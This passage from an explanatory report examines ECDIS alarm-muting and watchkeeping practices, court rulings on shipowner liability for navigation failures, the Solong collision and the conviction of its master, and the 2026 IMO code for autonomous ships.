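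Most speakers raised fatigue. Two Maryland pilots, local navigators who board ships to guide them through Chesapeake Bay, said the tired people they met on the bridge had often just finished handling cargo. One of them thought masters in effect relied entirely on the pilot. A teacher from the deck officers' union said ships broke the rule requiring six hours' rest more often than they kept it.

Other speakers said seafarers were losing training because companies had cut the junior posts in which they learned the work. A representative of Exxon's seamen complained that able seaman, a skilled job that people used to work up to, had become a starting position. A pilot added that the autopilot steered so much of the time that the person at the wheel might not know how to steer, and the second officer of the *Crown Princess* was in much the same position 17 years later.

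Exxon's seamen also said that crews postponed or neglected regular maintenance. Another union pointed out that when automatic equipment broke down, the remaining crew had to do its work by hand. The *Sea Serpent*'s chief engineer had kept his staff to prevent this.

The unions had jobs to protect, and they gave examples rather than counts. Their evidence on fatigue deserves more weight than the rest, because pilots see the crews of many companies. It is harder to show that small crews caused the fatigue. A two-year study of officers on ten West German ships with one-person bridges found physical signs of stress and body clocks that had only partly adapted to night watches after months of the same hours. But officers in large crews also stand night watches.

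What officers reported could differ from what measurements showed. On Norwegian ships, officers who stood watches alone were generally satisfied with the workload and with having no lookout, provided they did so only in open sea and good conditions and could call off the arrangement when they needed to.

### The joint ECDIS study

The MAIB and its Danish counterpart, the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB), had investigated groundings since 2008 in which officers did not use ECDIS as its designers and regulators intended. They wanted to know whether this was also true on ships that had not run aground. For their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), they interviewed 155 users, mostly from a set list of topics with follow-up questions where useful. They also observed voyages on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018.

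Users agreed that the main benefit of ECDIS was showing the ship's position continuously. Masters felt more confident in fog and narrow channels, and nearly all the masters of ships without paper charts said that they would not go back to them. Officers also liked to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart. If the radar echo of a coastline matches the charted coastline, the satellite position is probably right. This is a quick, independent check of the kind that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did not make.

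Some inspectors expected officers to plot bearings on the ECDIS as they would on paper, which is awkward with a trackball and seldom revealed any error. Many officers therefore regarded this approved check as a waste of time.

Some masters and pilots complained that officers stared at the screen instead of looking out. The observers found this was only partly true. In open water, such as the Bay of Biscay, officers rarely looked at the ECDIS because almost nothing on it moved, but they became absorbed in it when the surroundings got busy. Some officers said they looked out more than before because they no longer had to walk to the chart table.

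Beyond the position display, practice was often far from what designers had expected, as the full report published by DMAIB describes.

| Feature | What designers expected | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | Use it to separate safe water from unsafe | Worked around it or ignored it where the chart had too few depth contours to be useful |
| Alarms | Investigate each one | Muted them, disabled the sounder, left the triggers unset, or accepted alarms without looking |
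| Automatic route check | Read the list of dangers | Sometimes skipped it and checked the route by eye, or struggled to find the serious warnings among the trivial ones |
| Adjustable settings | Change them to suit the waters | Often kept the company's standard values, in some cases for fear of not being able to restore them |
| Manual | Look up unfamiliar functions | Usually asked the officer who planned the voyages |

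ECDIS alarms sounded most often where officers needed them least. In a buoyed channel in good visibility, with a pilot on board, the bridge team is already looking out of the window, but the alarms keep sounding because the ship is close to many charted dangers. Some dangers set off an alarm whatever the settings. On a coastal passage at night, with one officer who may not be looking at the screen, alarms are rarer and much more useful. The investigators found it hard to understand why officers disabled or ignored them there as well. A likely reason is that an officer who is unsure how to restore a setting will leave it as it is after the pilot has gone.

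Most users were confident in everyday tasks but had trouble explaining the safety settings, and some voyage planners did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth. The users' compulsory course typically lasted 40 hours. They then learned on the job, and stopped learning in any organised way once they could manage the daily work.

The study also concluded that officers' skills with paper charts were eroding, which made them less able to take over if ECDIS failed. Few had trained for a failure. Masters were reluctant to disconnect the GPS for a drill, so crews talked through the procedure around a table. But like the simulator experiments, the study did not measure a decline, because the investigators saw each crew only once.

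In a joint statement, published as MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, the heads of the two agencies wrote that beyond the position display "the picture was bleak". Most operators had disabled alarms or ignored alerts, and many seemed to have a limited understanding of the system. The study blamed the design more than the users, concluding that designers had apparently automated the alarms because the technology allowed it, without fully testing the results on different ships and in different waters. It also judged ECDIS and its chart data well below the standard needed to automate navigation further.

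### Making separate systems fit together

For her 2004 doctoral thesis at Linköping University in Sweden, Margareta Lützhöft, who had reexamined the *Royal Majesty* voyage with Dekker, visited 15 ships over four years to watch and interview mariners. She concluded that machines could not exchange information in ways that mariners found useful, so the mariners had to compare the displays, settle the differences and fit the equipment to the rules and to local practice. She called this integration work. Some of it remained even on bridges sold as integrated, because manufacturers did not always combine what mariners would have combined.

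In the 2018 interviews, a third officer on a container ship compared the position that another vessel broadcast, shown on the ECDIS, with the radar's plot of the same vessel. On highly integrated bridges, most users knew little about which sensor fed which display. This did not matter from day to day, but it would make faults harder to find. Crew lists and equipment certificates do not record integration work such as the officer's comparison, so an owner who removes a post may not know that its holder was doing it.

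### Why the study made no recommendations

After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB sent each recommendation to an organisation that could act on it. The joint study by DMAIB and the MAIB had no such organisation to send its main finding to, which was that the shipping industry had deep flaws in how it introduced technology. The study found that IMO had very few ways to collect users' experience and act on it, and that its committees were too bureaucratic and met too seldom. Manufacturers could follow the performance standards and still sell a system that officers found hard to use.

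Changing this would need international agreement, which the two agencies gave as their reason for making no recommendations. They hoped the study would prompt the industry to act, and suggested some directions, including standards that set goals instead of prescribing features, training based on electronic charts, and more detailed depth data. The agencies were candid about the limits of their influence, but without recommendations, no organisation had to reply.

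### Silencing an alarm, before and after an accident

Silencing an alarm can be sensible given what the officer knows. In an invented example, the ECDIS gives 60 alerts during a two-hour approach to port, and each takes 20 seconds to check. Checking them all would keep the officer looking at the screen for 20 minutes in crowded water. If one alert in 1,000 reveals a danger that the bridge team has not already seen, the officer would find one in about 17 approaches, after about five and a half hours of checking. The officer might make better use of that time by looking out.

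Surveys suggest that many officers reason this way, often with their captain's approval. *The use of mandatory equipment on board cargo ships* (Sampson, Acejo and colleagues, 2016) draws on 244 days at sea on eight ships, interviews with 152 seafarers on board and a later survey of 2,500 officers ashore. Of those asked in the survey, 42 per cent had switched off the watch alarm with the captain's permission, and 5 per cent without it. One officer had about 200 charts a week to correct at a table outside the range of the alarm's motion sensor, so he had to press a button every three minutes. Yet 87 per cent of deck officers thought the watch alarm should be compulsory.

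For other alarms, 24 per cent admitted to switching one off without checking what it indicated. The insurer Shipowners worded the question differently in a 2019 survey, quoted in the joint ECDIS study, and 45 per cent agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating. Among third officers, the most junior, 60 per cent agreed.

An accident investigator examines the one voyage on which the alarm might have helped. The investigator can easily find and report that the alarm was muted, but the hundreds of false alarms that led someone to mute it may have left no record. AMSA's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin issue 14* summarises a typical grounding, in which an alarm had been muted and nobody had enabled the route check function. None of the watchkeepers knew the safety settings, although they had completed forms saying they were familiar with the equipment.

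The joint study lists 15 groundings in which the way the crew had set up or used ECDIS was a factor. In eight of them the alarm made no sound. Someone had disabled or muted it in five, it was not working in two, and it was either unset or had failed in the eighth. On one of the ships, the *Umm Salal*, the crew had switched off the alarms to stop them sounding continuously.

These figures do not show that silencing alarms causes groundings. If about half of all ships sail with silenced alarms, about half of the ships that run aground will have them too, even if silencing them has no effect on the risk.

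The officer can still be at fault, because a captain's permission to mute an alarm does not remove the officer's own responsibility for safe navigation. The design of the ECDIS can make it reasonable to silence its alarms in a channel and restore them afterwards, and an officer who does so can defend that choice well to an investigator. Leaving them off during a night watch alone near the coast is much harder to defend, and the design does not excuse it.

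Equipment makers can reduce the problem by making fewer alerts audible. In the scheme described by ADMIRALTY (2026), the British chart publisher, cautions appear in yellow and are silent, so that sound is reserved for more serious alerts.

### How officers rate themselves

People do not always know, or admit, how they work. Sampson and colleagues promised confidentiality, and some seafarers admitted serious breaches. One officer said he filled in positions on paper charts afterwards to satisfy inspectors. Because others may have kept quiet, the 42 per cent figure for the officers surveyed is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers could not draw a random sample of the world's seafarers, but they surveyed people at training and welfare centres in five countries and avoided places where everyone had the same employer.

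Self-assessment is less reliable. Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues, in *From Paper to Digital* (March 2025), analysed answers that 154 active seafarers gave in 2021 and 2022. The median respondent chose the highest of five ratings when asked whether they knew ECDIS well enough to use it "proficiently and flawlessly". The interviewers in 2018 had found that most users struggled to explain its safety settings. The two groups were different people, and 61 per cent of the 154 held senior posts, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any survey of competence that does not also test the respondents.

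Hasanspahić and colleagues recruited partly through LinkedIn and by asking respondents to pass the questionnaire on, which favours people interested in the subject. Of the 154 respondents, 93 per cent said their company had a procedure for setting the safety contour, but they described several different ways of calculating it. Asked whether modern navigation had reduced officers' awareness and made them rely too much on electronic aids, 38 per cent agreed, 31 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question combined two claims, so respondents who accepted only one had no clear way to answer.

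These studies show that muting alarms and leaving settings unchanged are common among officers, but none connects these habits to later accidents or shows how much either adds to the risk of running aground. The findings also do not support simply returning to manual methods. In the same survey, 79 per cent of respondents had heard someone give the helmsman a wrong order in confined waters, and 85 per cent had seen a helmsman carry out an order wrongly.

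## What courts have decided about owners, masters and equipment

An officer who mutes an alarm seldom has to explain it if the voyage is uneventful. After an accident, a civil judge may have to decide who pays for the damage, and a criminal court whether anyone committed an offence. Civil judges have often held the shipowner liable in disputes over navigation equipment, while prosecutors have mostly charged whoever was on the bridge.

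### Seaworthiness, due diligence and the cap

A ship is seaworthy in law if it is fit to carry its cargo safely on the voyage ahead. Lord Hamblen (2021), in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, noted that judges have applied this idea beyond the hull to charts, plans of the ship's pipes, the system for maintaining the engine, and crew members with a "disabling want of skill" or a "disabling want of knowledge". An officer who holds a certificate but cannot work the ship's ECDIS might therefore make the ship unseaworthy. The usual test is whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have insisted on correcting it before the ship sailed. The answer depends on what the industry knows and does at the time, so the standard can rise as equipment improves.

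English law once made the shipowner guarantee that the ship was fit, however careful the owner had been. During the nineteenth century, shipping lines avoided this liability by adding more and more exceptions to their contracts, which cargo owners generally had to accept. The Hague Rules, an international convention of 1924, require the shipowner to exercise due diligence, which means reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. If the ship was unseaworthy, the owner must prove that it took this care. In exchange, the owner does not pay for cargo damage caused by the crew's mistakes in navigating or managing a seaworthy ship. More than 95 states have ratified the rules or a revised version of them.

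An owner does not meet its duty to make a ship seaworthy merely by hiring competent people. In the *Muncaster Castle* case of 1961, a fitter from a reputable repair firm did not properly tighten the nuts on inspection covers that had been opened for a survey, and the mistake was not visible. Rough weather loosened the covers, and seawater damaged the cargo. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the owner liable because an owner must answer for careless work by anyone it engages to make the ship seaworthy. An owner does not answer for a mistake the builder made before the owner took control of the ship, if a careful inspection would have missed it. Under this rule, an owner might escape liability for a wire that a shipyard fitted badly, like the one on the *Dali*, but not for one that its own electrician fitted badly.

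Limitation is a separate rule that caps what an owner has to pay. In Britain the cap depended on the ship's tonnage, so it could be far smaller than the damage. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, owners could claim the cap only by proving that the accident happened without their "actual fault or privity" (privity means roughly knowledge and consent). Owners therefore lost the cap through their own carelessness but not through a master's.

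That distinction is hard to apply to a company, which can be careless only through people. The House of Lords (1915) faced this problem in a case about a ship that put to sea with defective boilers. The managing director who ran the ship knew about the defects or could have found out. He gave the captain and chief engineer no special instructions and did not stop the ship from sailing, so the owners lost the cap. In the 1920s the House of Lords also took the cap away from owners who had not passed the builders' loading instructions to the master. The same reasoning could apply to an owner who files away a manufacturer's warning about how an autopilot fails.

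### Tugs without working radios, 1932

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. One tug master who had heard the substance of the morning forecast went into the breakwater as a precaution, and three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong". The two tugs that stayed at sea carried radio receivers, but these belonged to the masters and did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter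 if he had heard a forecast like the evening one.

The tugs' owner could point to custom, since only one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers. The law required radio only so that a ship could call for help. Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But he held that an industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must have the last word. He found the tugs unseaworthy without receivers, since a suitable one was cheap and reasonably reliable. Tugs hauling half a mile of heavy barges could do little once a storm had caught them, and they could learn of some dangers only by radio.

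The barges were also unseaworthy, because they leaked and their pumps failed. The court held the tugs and barges jointly liable to the cargo owners and required the tugs to pay half the value of the lost barges.

Under this decision, an owner cannot defend outdated bridge equipment merely by showing that competitors use the same equipment. But the decision concerned a weather receiver, which gave the master information without replacing any of the crew's work. Hand's reasoning gives much weaker support to the claim that an owner must buy a machine that replaces a watchkeeper, because the benefit of such a machine is harder to establish.

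### A master who glanced at the radar, 1965

The *Lady Gwendolen* belonged to the brewery Guinness, which ran a few ships as a sideline. In dense fog, the ship's master took it at full speed up the Crosby Channel towards Liverpool and sank the *Freshfield*, which was at anchor. He admitted that without radar he would have anchored outside the channel, yet he only glanced at the radar screen from time to time. Having radar led him to take more risk although he was no better informed, and Lee and Sanquist later suspected that navigation aids more generally have this effect.

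Guinness admitted liability and asked for the cap. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the owners of the *Freshfield* replied that nobody at Guinness had effectively controlled how its masters navigated. The Court of Appeal agreed and refused the cap. The marine superintendent had paid too little attention to what the master did in fog and had not raised it with his superiors. The judges also blamed the ships' registered manager, the head of the traffic department that ran the ships, and everyone concerned up to the board. *The Lady Gwendolen* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1965) describes the duty they had neglected as impressing on the master the urgency of using radar in fog.

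The *Freshfield*'s owners also argued more broadly that safe navigation in fog is too important for an owner to delegate, so any failure by the master must be the owner's actual fault. The judges rejected this because an owner is liable for other people's mistakes in carrying out a duty it cannot delegate, but lost the cap only if it was itself to blame. Although Guinness was mainly a brewer, it had to manage its ships as well as a shipping company should if it wanted the benefit of the cap.

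Polsteam, an owner with about a hundred ships, took radar more seriously and fared better in another case about its use in fog, summarised in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter. The judge found fault with a captain and his staff, but they were not the company's directing mind, the people whose faults counted as its own. The senior managers had understood the problem and impressed its urgency on their masters. Polsteam's size also helped, because the careless staff were several levels below the directing mind.

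### A chart that nobody had corrected, 1984

On 14 March 1977, off Hartlepool in north-east England, the anchor of the tanker *Marion* fouled and severely damaged the oil pipeline from the Ekofisk field in the North Sea to Teesside. The master had been using a chart without the latest corrections, and the owners admitted that his negligence was partly to blame. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *The Marion* (1982) puts the claim at about $25 million and the cap on the owners' liability at about £982,000.

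The first judge allowed the cap, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *The Marion* (1983), the appeal judgment clarified owners' responsibility for supervising masters and keeping charts up to date. The House of Lords also refused the cap, as Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *The Marion* (1984) reports. Management ashore was at fault because it had left the charts to the master without a proper system for checking them.

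Lord Brandon, whom Hamblen quotes, said that safe navigation requires a ship to have current charts on board, and that these be kept corrected or at least corrected before use. It also requires the crew to destroy old charts or keep them separate so that nobody confuses them with the current ones.

Earlier cases in which owners lost their liability cap had mostly concerned an unsafe ship or unsafe tackle. Owners could assume that appointing a competent master was enough to cover navigation. After the *Lady Gwendolen* and the *Marion*, they also had to supervise how the master used the equipment and check the data the master relied on.

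### A warning missing from the plan, 2021

The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground on 18 May 2011 while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen for Hong Kong. It was using paper charts. At the time, either paper or electronic charts satisfied SOLAS, according to EGA Legal's *CMA CGM LIBRA bound for the Supreme Court*.

A notice on board warned of "numerous depths less than the charted" in the port and its approaches. It also gave the least depth in the buoyed channel, which was enough for the ship at any state of the tide. A prudent officer would have concluded that the ship was safe only inside the channel. But the crew did not mark the warning on the chart or include it in the passage plan, which officers complete before sailing to set out the route and its dangers from berth to berth. The master decided to leave the channel to pass west of a buoy, and the ship hit a shoal that the chart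 did not show.

Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners claimed some $13 million under general average, a principle by which everyone with property on a ship shares the cost of saving it. About 8 per cent of the cargo owners refused to pay their share, roughly $800,000, arguing that the shipowners had caused the loss by sending an unseaworthy ship to sea.

The owners had employed a competent master, supplied the right chart and the notice, and run a safety management system that even the other side's expert did not criticise. They argued that planning a passage is part of navigation, and that the Hague Rules exempt owners from liability for their crews' mistakes in navigation.

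The trial judge, the Court of Appeal and all five judges of the UK Supreme Court rejected this. Hamblen, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, accepted that planning a passage is navigation, but held that the exception could not protect an owner whose ship had been unseaworthy from the start of the voyage through lack of due diligence. The owner is responsible for the carelessness of officers who prepare the ship for sea, because they are doing the owner's work. The trial judge had found it "inconceivable" that a prudent owner would have let the ship leave with that plan, and most unlikely that the master would have left the channel if the chart had carried the warning.

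The owner's liability for lost or damaged cargo therefore depends heavily on when somebody made the mistake.

| What went wrong | Does the owner answer for the cargo? |
|---|---|
| Officers left a serious danger out of the plan before sailing | Yes, even if they were competent and the company's procedures were good |
| Officers failed to follow or monitor a good plan at sea | Generally no |
| Officers failed at sea because the company had no proper system or had not taken care over their competence | Yes |
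| A builder left a hidden defect that a careful inspection would not reveal | Generally no |

The third officer of the *Ovit*, who planned the route over the Varne Bank, made the kind of mistake described in the first row. If the cargo had been lost under these rules, the company's thorough written procedures would probably not have protected it. On the *CFL Performer*, the chief officer redrew the route at sea, which suggests that the second row applies. But the company had neglected both ECDIS training and procedures, so a cargo owner could have relied on the third row.

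Hamblen acknowledged that the decision might bring more claims against owners and their insurers. He thought the real cause of many groundings would still be a failure at sea. Some American judgments contain statements against his view, but he noted that a US Supreme Court decision of 1901 supports it. The reasoning also applies to ships with electronic charts, because their officers still have to plan the passage.

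### A stronger cap and more duties ashore

The *Lady Gwendolen* and *Marion* cases would probably end differently today. In 1976 governments agreed the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, which Britain has applied since 1986. It raised the liability cap and made it much harder to break.

| | Merchant Shipping Act 1894 | 1976 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the point | The owner, to keep the cap | The claimant, to break it |
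| What they have to prove | That the accident happened without the owner's actual fault or privity | That the owner personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss would probably result |

Directors who fail to ask how a master uses his radar are careless, but few claimants could prove that the directors knew a collision would probably follow. The United States never joined the convention, and owners there still rely on the 1851 law, whose test is closer to the old British one. In November 2026 the owners of the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt*, which had hit a docked river cruise ship, were trying to limit their liability (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*, 2026). In the *Dali* litigation, the federal court in Maryland has dismissed most of the remaining civil damage claims (The Maritime Executive, *Judge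 Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*).

The International Safety Management Code pulls in the other direction. IMO adopted it in 1993, after disasters that included the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, in which 193 people died. The code became compulsory through SOLAS, for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other cargo ships in 2002. It requires the company that runs a ship to:

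- write down its safety procedures and the master's authority;
- make new crew members familiar with their duties;
- identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, and test the standby arrangements;
- report and analyse accidents and near misses, and audit its own practice;
- name a person ashore, with direct access to the highest level of management, to monitor safety on each ship.

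After an accident, these procedures, audits and reports can show what managers ashore knew. They also give a cargo owner a way around the exception for navigation errors, because an officer's mistake at sea counts as the company's failure if the company had no proper system. A company with a good system can still be liable for a defective plan, as the *Libra* owners found.

The code has made it easier to prove that a company was at fault, but it has not changed the test for breaking the cap. If a director ignored a report that a ship always sails with its watch alarm off, that might be evidence of recklessness. If the report reached only the safety manager, a claimant would have to argue that the manager's knowledge was the company's own, much as the *Freshfield*'s owners did in 1965 but against a stricter test. Owners therefore usually pay up to a fixed sum, most of which their insurers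 cover.

### The Solong and R v Motin

At 09:47 UK time on 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong*, bound from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, struck the tanker *Stena Immaculate* at about 16 knots. The tanker was anchored off the Humber estuary, carrying about 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The fuel ignited, and Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old able seaman at the *Solong*'s bow, died.

The master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) states that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on its bridge. In a reply reported by gCaptain, Crowley, the tanker's manager, said that the requirements for a ship at anchor differ from those for one under way and that its ship had complied.

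It was daylight, so the STCW exception for a lone lookout could have applied. But the interim report gives the reported visibility as patchy, between a quarter of a mile and two miles, which would make the exception hard to justify. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* treats the absence of lookouts as a violation. At the trial, however, prosecutors told the jury that the tanker was visible to the naked eye 12 minutes before the collision, when it was about three miles off. The MAIB warned that its early account might change.

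No one was posted as lookout on the *Solong*, although it had 14 people on board and a legal minimum of nine. The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes of the watch on the bridge with Motin, but keeping a lookout was not their job.

Motin stood trial in London for gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution had to prove that he owed Pernia a duty of care and breached it, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, that the breach caused the death, and that the negligence was "truly, exceptionally bad" (Crown Prosecution Service, *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence*, 2026). The jury convicted him unanimously on 2 February 2026.

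A jury gives no reasons, so the judge had to decide what had happened on the bridge before passing sentence. Motin said in his defence that he had seen the tanker and then misunderstood his steering controls. Baker (2026) examined this defence step by step in *R v Vladimir Motin*.

| Time before the collision | Motin's account | What the judge thought |
|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes | | Motin had probably stopped keeping a proper lookout by about now |
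| 37 minutes | | The *Solong*'s radar first picked up the tanker |
| 30 minutes, 8 miles | He identified the risk of collision | He probably never did |
| 12 minutes, 3 miles | He was watching the tanker by eye | He would have seen that it was at anchor and would not have waited |
| 4 minutes, 1 mile | He tried to switch to manual steering but pressed the wrong button | Very unlikely |
| Just under 2 minutes, half a mile | He believed he had no steering and carried on at full speed | He knew he had room for an emergency stop and would have ordered one |

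Motin claimed mode confusion. He said that the autopilot button was lit, but that he mistook the robot's head on its sticker for a smiley face, which he thought meant manual steering. Baker called this a lie. Another master had added the stickers in December 2023 because the printed labels had worn away. He explained them to Motin in April 2024, and Motin sailed with them for months without difficulty. After abandoning ship, Motin said nothing to his crew about losing the steering.

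People do make such mistakes. The crew of the *Manawanui* believed that their thrusters had failed when in fact the autopilot was on. Baker accepted that errors with familiar equipment can confuse people, and noted that the experts at the trial were master mariners with no special knowledge of behavioural science. He rejected Motin's explanation because of the strong evidence in that particular case, so his decision does not justify doubting every officer who says that a display misled them.

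Baker concluded that Motin had probably not noticed the tanker until the moment of impact or just before it, and sentenced him on that basis. He thought this was bad, but less serious than Motin's own account, in which he saw the collision coming and neither stopped the engine nor warned his crew. Baker also found that sounding the general alarm would surely have saved Pernia.

### The alarm that was off

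Motin had routinely sailed with the watch alarm switched off. Baker said this knowingly flouted SOLAS and called Motin "a serious accident waiting to happen". But he declined to find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, saying such a finding would be speculative.

This caution was justified. Baker found that Motin was not looking out but did not find that he was asleep, and nobody else established whether he was. The alarm would very probably have woken him or called another officer in time if he had dozed off, because the tanker was on the radar for more than half an hour. But if he was awake and absorbed in something else, he could have reset the alarm and gone back to what he was doing.

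The disabled alarm still affected the sentence. The guideline range was three to seven years, and Baker put the offence at the top before considering Motin's good record. He gave that record much less weight than he otherwise would have because the disabled alarm showed complacency. He sentenced Motin to six years, of which Motin must serve at least four.

Broomhall (2026), in *A landmark moment for maritime criminal accountability*, saw wider importance in the verdict. The verdict may make other masters hesitate to disable an alarm. But Sampson and colleagues found that the practice is common, and very few of the officers who admitted to it will ever face a court.

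The Crown Prosecution Service described Motin as solely responsible for the ship's navigation, and its account of the case mentions no charge against the ship's owner or manager. A court that tries only the master has little reason to ask what the company knew. The safety management code raises questions such as whether an audit had ever tested the alarm and whether anyone ashore knew the master stood his watches alone. An auditor could easily have missed the alarm, since voyage recorders did not store its state. The MAIB said in 2025 that its investigation of the *Solong* would cover watchkeeping practices, crewing and fatigue.

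### Whether the master is a crumple zone

In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave a name to the suspicion that such cases punish the wrong person. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly protect the system and its designers, because people blame the operator, who was nearest to the failure but had little control over what the system did. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009.

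The idea fits an accident only if the person blamed lacked practical control and the blame spared others who had more control.

Motin does not meet the first condition. The prosecution's experts found no fault in the navigation equipment. The radar had shown the tanker for more than half an hour, and he could have turned, stopped or sounded an alarm at almost any point. He had also switched off one of the safeguards. The second condition can't be judged until somebody examines the company's part.

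The second officer of the *Crown Princess* is a much better fit, because he had little control of the ship he took over, yet the NTSB listed his actions ahead of his seniors' mistakes in its probable cause. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer falls between the two, because the equipment had misled him but he had also misled the master. In the naval cases, individuals faced discipline after the *John S. McCain* collision and charges over the *Manawanui*, although investigators had found widespread failures of training and oversight.

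The civil judgments mostly contradict the idea. In each of the four cases, a master had made a decision that turned out badly, but the judges focused on what the owner had failed to supply, supervise, correct or prepare. Lawyers remember those cases partly because the owner lost, so the cases don't show how often owners pay. Polsteam kept its liability cap, and many disputes never reach a judgment.

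Part of the difference comes from who brings the case and what they have to prove. A cargo owner seeking compensation sues the company that has insurance, and under the Hague Rules that company has to prove that it took care. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier against one person with a voyage recorder running than against a company whose decisions were spread over several offices and years. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty. A 2007 British law lets a jury consider how a company's senior management organised its activities as a whole, so a case against a shipping company is at least easier to formulate.

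The penalties also differ in kind. Guinness and the owners of the *Marion* lost the right to cap the damages they owed, and the *Libra*'s owners could not recover about $800,000. None of the managers whose supervision the judges criticised went to prison for it.

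## The 2026 code for autonomous ships and the AI already on crewed bridges

Every master in those court cases was on board. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a master may command a cargo ship from an office on land but remains responsible for its safe operation. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July.

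IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Governments are meant to gather experience during the voluntary years, but the committee ran out of time in May to decide how, and postponed the decision to its December 2026 session. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the classification society DNV, notes that governments can adopt the binding version before this phase is complete.

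### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS. It excludes passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invited governments to apply it, where practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

IMO earlier sorted ships into four levels of autonomy, listed in the law firm Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026). They range from a crewed ship with some automated help to a ship that makes its own decisions. The code instead applies to individual functions. If a ship has a full crew for mooring, maintenance and cooking, and software handles only collision avoidance, the code can apply to collision avoidance alone.

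The code covers a ship with added automation only if the technology is autonomous or remotely operated and augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. The flag state must also judge that complying with the existing rules would be "impracticable or insufficient".

The code defines equipment as autonomous if, under specified conditions, it determines "control actions" without human intervention. Control actions include acquiring and analysing information as well as making decisions and carrying them out, so a literal reading would cover the automatic radar plotting of the 1970s. In practice, most cases therefore depend on the flag state's judgement, and two flag states could reach different answers about identical ships.

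An owner who wants approval has to describe how the ship will operate, assess the risks, and test the systems in full-scale trials as well as any simulation. The ship must meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, then issues a certificate with a record that lists which tasks are assigned to people, which are assigned to software, and every authorised departure from the ordinary rules.

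### A master in another place

A remote operations centre is a place off the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The master may work there only if nobody is on board the ship. Otherwise, the master should be on board. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, with only one responsible at a time, and whoever takes over must have time to become familiar with the ship and its situation. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the STCW convention requires of seafarers.

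The STCW convention requires the officer of the watch to be physically on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as a chart room. The code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a place, even if it is hundreds of miles away. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to justify this, and that the provision should not change the binding watchkeeping rules.

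Whoever is responsible for the ship, on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions "as appropriate", and override it. The override must be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Several other provisions would have helped in accidents on crewed ships.

| What the code recommends | An accident where this was missing |
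|---|---|
| Only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays show which | *John S. McCain*: the crew did not know which console had the steering |
| Remote operators can tell which systems they can control, and from where | *Manawanui*: the bridge team did not realise that the autopilot was on |
| One alert for each situation where practicable, with few at high priority | *Viking Sky*: about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds, all at the same priority |
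| The master verifies and approves a route before the navigation system can use it | *Ovit*: the master did not check the route over the bank |
| Records last at least 30 days and show what the automated systems decided | *Ovit*: investigators recovered one position from the ECDIS for that night |

The code would not have applied to any of these ships, two of which were naval vessels and one a passenger ship. Ordinary crewed ships still follow the older rules, although IMO is working on one of the problems in the table. According to DNV, the committee endorsed a plan to finish standards for engine control room alarms by 2028, so that engineers do not get more alerts than they can handle in a crisis.

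The code is much vaguer about how people are to stay ready. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software, and should have "ample time" to do so. Watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness". The code does not give a method for achieving this, so Bainbridge's objection about idle operators remains unanswered. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee put that off until the experience-building phase.

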